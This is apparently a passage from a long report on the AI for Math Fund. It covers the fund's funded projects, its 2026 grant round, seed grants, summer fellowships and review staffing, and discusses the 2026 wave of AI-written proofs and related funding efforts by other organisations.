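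His colleague Andrew Sutherland gives an example from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At one point Wiles needs an elliptic curve to behave well at either the prime 3 or the prime 5. A curve that failed at both would correspond to a point with rational coordinates on another curve, X₀(15). That curve has only finitely many such points, and none of them comes from the type of elliptic curve Wiles was considering. Computer algebra systems can verify this easily, but checking it by hand is unrealistic, and formalizing it may be hard too.

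The link would also avoid repeating thousands of processor-years of computation. But a database entry could be wrong, and Lean would then accept whatever followed from it. Users can have Lean list the unproved assumptions a theorem depends on, so they can at least see what remains to be checked.

Chris Birkbeck wrote in Morrison and colleagues' thread that the team's first priority on the Mathlib side was to define the objects in the database, starting with elliptic curves, number fields and modular forms.

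### Getting Macaulay2 to help with a proof

The project to connect Lean with the algebra system Macaulay2 has already produced a working tool. Ballard, Leykin and colleagues explain it in *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean* with the small problem of proving that (x + y)⁴ = 0 if x and y are rational numbers with 2x = 0 and 3y = 0.

Their tactic, `m2idealmem`, sends the three expressions to Macaulay2, which looks for a way to write (x + y)⁴ as a multiple of 2x plus a multiple of 3y. It finds

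$$(x+y)^4=\left(\tfrac12x^3+2x^2y+3xy^2+2y^3\right)(2x)+\left(\tfrac13y^3\right)(3y).$$

This equation is a certificate, an answer that is easy to check once someone has found it. Lean's automatic tactic `grind` confirms that the two sides are equal. Since 2x and 3y are both zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the proof is finished.

The tool is not yet much use in practice. Ballard and colleagues have no example in which it succeeds and `grind` alone fails. In one large problem, Macaulay2 finished in a few seconds, but one of the polynomials in its answer had 16,024 terms, and Lean could not handle the result. The team is working on a more efficient way to represent polynomials in Lean and wants to store certificates in files so that people can check a proof without installing Macaulay2.

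The design may make the tool easier to maintain because the two programs exchange only problems and certificates, so a change in either programming language is less likely to break the connection. An earlier Lean tactic of this kind, `polyrith`, is defunct. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Bridging Proof and Computation* also promises to let Macaulay2 users generate Lean proofs, but the published work starts from Lean.

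### Checking a student's proof

Renaissance Philanthropy's *LeanTutor* describes Gireeja Ranade's project at Berkeley, which is for undergraduates learning to write proofs. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, the system formalizes it, and a proof assistant checks it. The system then uses the result to work out a next step and advise the student.

Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even and writes "m = a + a and n = a + a, so m + n is even". The conclusion is true, but the student has assumed that m and n are equal. Lean would reject a faithful translation because nothing in the problem implies n = a + a, and the tutor could suggest using a different letter for the second number. The translator must not fix the proof, because if it changed a to b in the second equation, Lean would accept the result and the student would never learn about the mistake.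 There is more reason to fix such mistakes when translating research papers.

### Searching for proofs and redesigning the models

Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton are developing a theory of how to search for proofs and algorithms based on that theory. According to UCLA, they will first try to find proofs in resolution, a simple logical system in which some facts have only very long proofs, as Haken showed.

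Resolution has one rule. From "A or B" and "not A or C", one may conclude "B or C". To show that a set of conditions is impossible to satisfy, a program applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. For example, "A or B" and "not A or B" together give B, which contradicts a third condition, "not B". With thousands of conditions, there are many pairs to combine and most don't help reach a contradiction, so the program may never find a proof even when a short one exists.

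The researchers also plan to apply machine learning to Sidorenko's conjecture, a major open problem when they won the grant. It concerns networks, or graphs, made of points and the edges between them. Take a small graph H whose points form two groups, with edges only between the groups. Place each point of H on a random point of a large graph G, and let t(H, G) be the probability that every edge of H lands on an edge of G. If p is this probability for a single edge and H has e edges, the conjecture says that

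$$t(H,G)\ge p^e.$$

When H is a path with two edges, the proof is short. If the middle point lands on a point of G that has edges to a fraction d of all points, both ends land correctly with probability d². The average of d² is at least the square of the average of d, which is p². For many other graphs, nobody had found a proof.

Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò at Cambridge want to change the models themselves. A language model usually reads a proof state, the current goals and assumptions, as a string of text. Text can obscure how the parts of a proof state depend on each other. For instance, if two goals contain the same unknown number, choosing it in one goal also fixes it in the other.

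Renaissance Philanthropy's *New Categorical and Topological Foundations for AI and Machine Learning* proposes neural networks built on category theory and sheaf theory. Category theory studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, and sheaf theory studies how local pieces of information fit together when they agree on their overlaps. A network built this way might automatically keep track of the shared unknown. The project description claims only that the new designs "may" capture important structure and "may" show how to connect machine learning with traditional mathematics.

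## The 2026 round, seed grants and fellowships

Less than six months after the first awards, XTX Markets committed another $13.5 million, which brought the fund's total to $31.5 million. Of this new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of core grants, the fund's main awards, and $3 million was for micro-grants and field building. Renaissance Philanthropy dated its announcement 5 March 2025, but the year is wrong, because the text mentions the 29 winners of September 2025 and a deadline of 30 March 2026.

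At the first round's average of about $620,000, $10.5 million would pay for about 17 core grants. There would be only ten if every winner received the maximum, and more than 17 if the average grant were smaller. XTX also doubled the first round's budget after seeing the applications, and it could do so again. If the second call drew 280 submissions, as the first did, 17 awards would mean a success rate of about 6%.

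### What changed in the second call

Applicants had to send an abstract by 30 March 2026. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, the fund would by early May invite successful applicants to write full proposals, and would make its decisions in August. The call was still open worldwide, and the open-access rule and the business-as-usual test still applied.

| | First round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
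| Money | $9.2 million, later about $18 million | $10.5 million |
| Grant size | Up to $1 million for 12 to 24 months | $100,000 to $1 million for 12 to 24 months |
| First step | Short web form by 10 January 2025 | Abstract by 30 March 2026 |
| Second step | Full proposal by 3 March 2025, then interview | Invitations to write a full proposal by early May 2026 |
| Planned decisions | 7 to 11 April 2025 | August 2026 |
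| Stated priorities | Production-grade tools, datasets, field building, breakthrough ideas | Automation, datasets, infrastructure, field building, high-risk ideas |

Applicants had 25 days for the first step instead of 36. The fund allowed itself at least four months to decide instead of three, which was probably wise after the delay in the first round.

The priorities were close to the old ones, but the fund now explicitly asked for projects of different sizes and at different stages, such as exploratory ideas, proofs of concept, new features and upgrades. A team with a working search tool for Mathlib could therefore ask for money to extend it to Isabelle's library without presenting this as a new product. Grants for upgrades also partly answer Shreyas Srinivas's question about who pays for a tool after its first grant. They can cover a large improvement, though probably not years of small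 repairs.

The fund's page links to a full call document with the eligibility criteria and review timelines. A search on 6 December 2026 found neither that document nor a list of the 2026 awards. The awards may be delayed again, because a five-month wait like the first round's would last until January 2027.

### Seed grants

The fund's first two calls for core grants opened 15 months apart, which is a long time to hold on to an idea in this field. Seed grants pay up to $100,000, and the fund reviews applications as they arrive. They cover four kinds of work:

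- early research or prototypes in automated theorem proving, AI-assisted proof or mathematical reasoning
- datasets and benchmarks
- experiments with tools, such as a first connection between an AI system and a proof assistant
- events and teaching materials, such as workshops and tutorials.

Suppose a researcher thinks a small model could predict whether an automatic tactic will solve a Lean goal within ten seconds, so that a proof search could skip attempts likely to fail. To test this, they could run the tactic on 10,000 goals from Mathlib, record which ones it solves, train the model on most of the results and test it on the rest. If the model does no better than guessing, the fund has lost at most $100,000, about a sixth of an average core grant. If it works, the researcher can cite the results in an application for a core grant, which could pay for turning the model into a tool for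 others to use.

The fund appears to have intended seed grants as a route to larger ones. *Renaissance Foundation*, a funding notice from the Israeli university Technion, describes them as faster, 12-month awards for testing early ideas that "could lead to larger follow-on projects". Nothing suggests that a successful seed grant guarantees a core grant.

Because the fund reviews applications as they arrive, it cannot compare each one with those that come later in the year. If it spends heavily in spring, it may have little left for a better idea in autumn. The $3 million would pay for 30 full-size seed grants, but it also has to cover other field building.

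The seed grants were probably still open in early December 2026. Technion's notice, which was online in August, says that the fund accepts applications on a rolling basis, and the search on 6 December found no announcement that the grants had closed. The notice also gives the date 31 December 2026, which could be the fund's own deadline or just the university's way of listing a programme that has none.

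### Seven students in funded teams

The fund also placed students with teams that had won grants in 2025. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* offered seven places from 15 June to 21 August 2026, with a stipend of $20,000 to $30,000 for the ten weeks. The stipends therefore totalled between $140,000 and $210,000, less than many single core grants. Applicants sent a CV, one or two paragraphs about their interests and experience, and their first and second choices of project.

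| Project | The student's work | Who could apply | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements | Formalizing recent results with AI tools | Master's, PhD | London, hybrid |
| BRIDGE | Tools for searching large collections of formalized mathematics | Master's, PhD | Ljubljana, hybrid |
| Constraining LLMs for Theorem Proving | Making language models write grammatical Lean | PhD | London |
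| Copilots for Isabelle | AI assistants that write proofs or document code | All levels | Sheffield, London or Copenhagen, hybrid |
| Lean Game Server | Turning undergraduate exercises into game levels with hints | Undergraduate, master's | Belgrade, hybrid, or remote |
| Reasoning about reactive programs | Formalizing theory in Isabelle | All levels | York |
| MathBench | Measuring how accurately AI translates mathematics into formal language | Master's, PhD | Remote |

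Undergraduates could apply for only three of the seven projects. Renaissance Philanthropy paid for travel if a student had to move temporarily, but it could not sponsor visas, and every project with a physical location was in Europe. An undergraduate in India or the United States with no right to work in Europe could therefore choose only the Lean Game Server.

The notice for the PhD placement at Imperial, also titled *AI for Math Summer Fellowship*, explains what that student would do. A language model writes one token, a word or symbol, at a time, and picks each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Ordinarily it can pick a token that makes the line ungrammatical. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows at that point, removes the others and rescales what is left. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's original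 probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'(t)=\frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s\in A}p(s)}.$$

For example, a model has written `(f : ℕ` and gives `]` a probability of 50%, `)` 30% and `→` 20%. A square bracket cannot close a round one, so the grammar rules out `]`, and the other two probabilities rise to 60% and 40%. Both remaining options are grammatical, but `)` makes f a natural number, while `→` makes it a function. The grammar cannot be used to tell which one the mathematician meant, and it also allows many false statements.

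The student had ten weeks to produce documented open-source code, a comparison with the unconstrained model, a draft contribution to a research paper and a final presentation. The notice justified the project on the grounds that even the best models had only modest success at writing syntactically correct Lean. That reason was much weaker by the time the fellowships ended, because Claude had finished its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem four days earlier. The method could still be useful for small, cheap models that mathematicians run on their own computers.

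### Who reviews the proposals

Renaissance Philanthropy advertised for someone to run the fund's grant cycles, keep external reviewers on schedule and help new reviewers and advisors get started. The job, *Program Associate, AI for Math*, had a November deadline and did not require any knowledge of mathematics or AI.

The technical assessment is a separate job. Renaissance Philanthropy advertised it as *Technical Associate, AI for Math*, with a deadline of 26 June 2026, and asked for a PhD in mathematics, computer science or a related science. The associate assesses proposals for core and seed grants with the fund's Principal Scientist, checking whether the mathematics is rigorous and the machine learning relevant. The associate also tests grantees' technical solutions and automates parts of the review process. The advertisement does not specify whether an AI system would help judge proposals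 or only handle routine administration.

In August the fund looked for one to three part-time contractors with PhD-level knowledge, for 5 to 15 hours a week at $70 to $90 an hour. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Technical Contributor, AI for Math Fund* (2026) lists three roles, one of them in evaluation. That person supports the technical review of core and seed grants, combines the reviewers' comments and helps draft feedback for applicants, most of whom are turned down.

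The associate and contractors probably arrived too late to help much with the 2026 core grants. The fund planned to choose among the abstracts by early May, before the associate's application deadline, and to make its final decisions in August, before the contractors' deadline of 4 September. They could still help with seed grants and any later round. The advertisements also don't specify who makes the final decision, how many reviewers read each proposal, or what happens when a reviewer works on the same problem as an applicant.

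### The fund's priorities after a year of AI proofs

The fund set its 2026 priorities in March, and AI-written proofs became far more common in the months after. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on about 4,000 problems. A day later it withdrew three and revised 14. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that in one of the withdrawn manuscripts the AI had used +1 where the paper's own convention required −1. With the correct sign, a count that had to be zero was not, so a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two withdrawn manuscripts used the same construction.

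Such mistakes strengthen the case for open checking tools. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if the formal definitions had followed the paper's convention. About 42% of the main results came with Lean material, and OpenAI warns in its repository that results without a Lean proof may still contain errors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Tools that explain proofs also matter more now. Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said he gave up within the first few pages of OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Terence Tao has warned that AI may produce proofs faster than people can check and understand them.

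Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October came to similar conclusions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained. It also recommends that universities give credit for maintaining open-source projects when they hire and promote, as Srinivas had asked when the fund opened, and that turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics be treated as a contribution in its own right.

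The case against funding these tools is that companies will build them anyway. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math, Inc. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon says the companies are interested because they believe general intelligence requires both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics. If he is right, they have a commercial reason to build provers and autoformalization systems, and a grant for another one may fail the business-as-usual test.

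This argument is convincing for general-purpose provers but much less so for the work that follows a proof. OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts before all of them had Lean proofs, and mathematicians have since set up a shared repository to correct unclear arguments and incomplete citations. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is complete but cannot yet be incorporated into Mathlib. A company can announce a theorem without making its code reusable or its argument readable. It might do both later, and AI may soon make that easy, but for now this work fits the fund's purpose better than another prover would.

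The Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October (Simons Foundation, 2026). The money supports workshops, conferences and other activities in which mathematicians assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. Each company is contributing $5 million, and Anthropic's share includes computing power and access to Claude as well as cash. The AI for Math Fund has about twice as much money but spends most of it on research, software and data. The two programmes could complement each other, since reviewers at Simons workshops will need good tools and the fund's grantees will need people to try theirs. On 19 October, the Simons Foundation also invited applications for *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), due on 1 December.

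OpenAI's pledge followed a backlash. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) points out that the companies supplying the AI tools are also helping to pay for the standards that will govern them. The AI for Math Fund avoids that conflict because its donor is a trading firm.

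XTX has also begun to pay for work on explaining proofs. According to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026), the firm is funding a Langlands Lab, which is led by Kevin Buzzard and named after a programme that looks for connections between number theory and other fields. The lab plans to produce results verified in Lean, papers that explain them to other mathematicians, and free interactive tools for working through difficult proofs. The £5 million grant is several times larger than any the AI for Math Fund can make.
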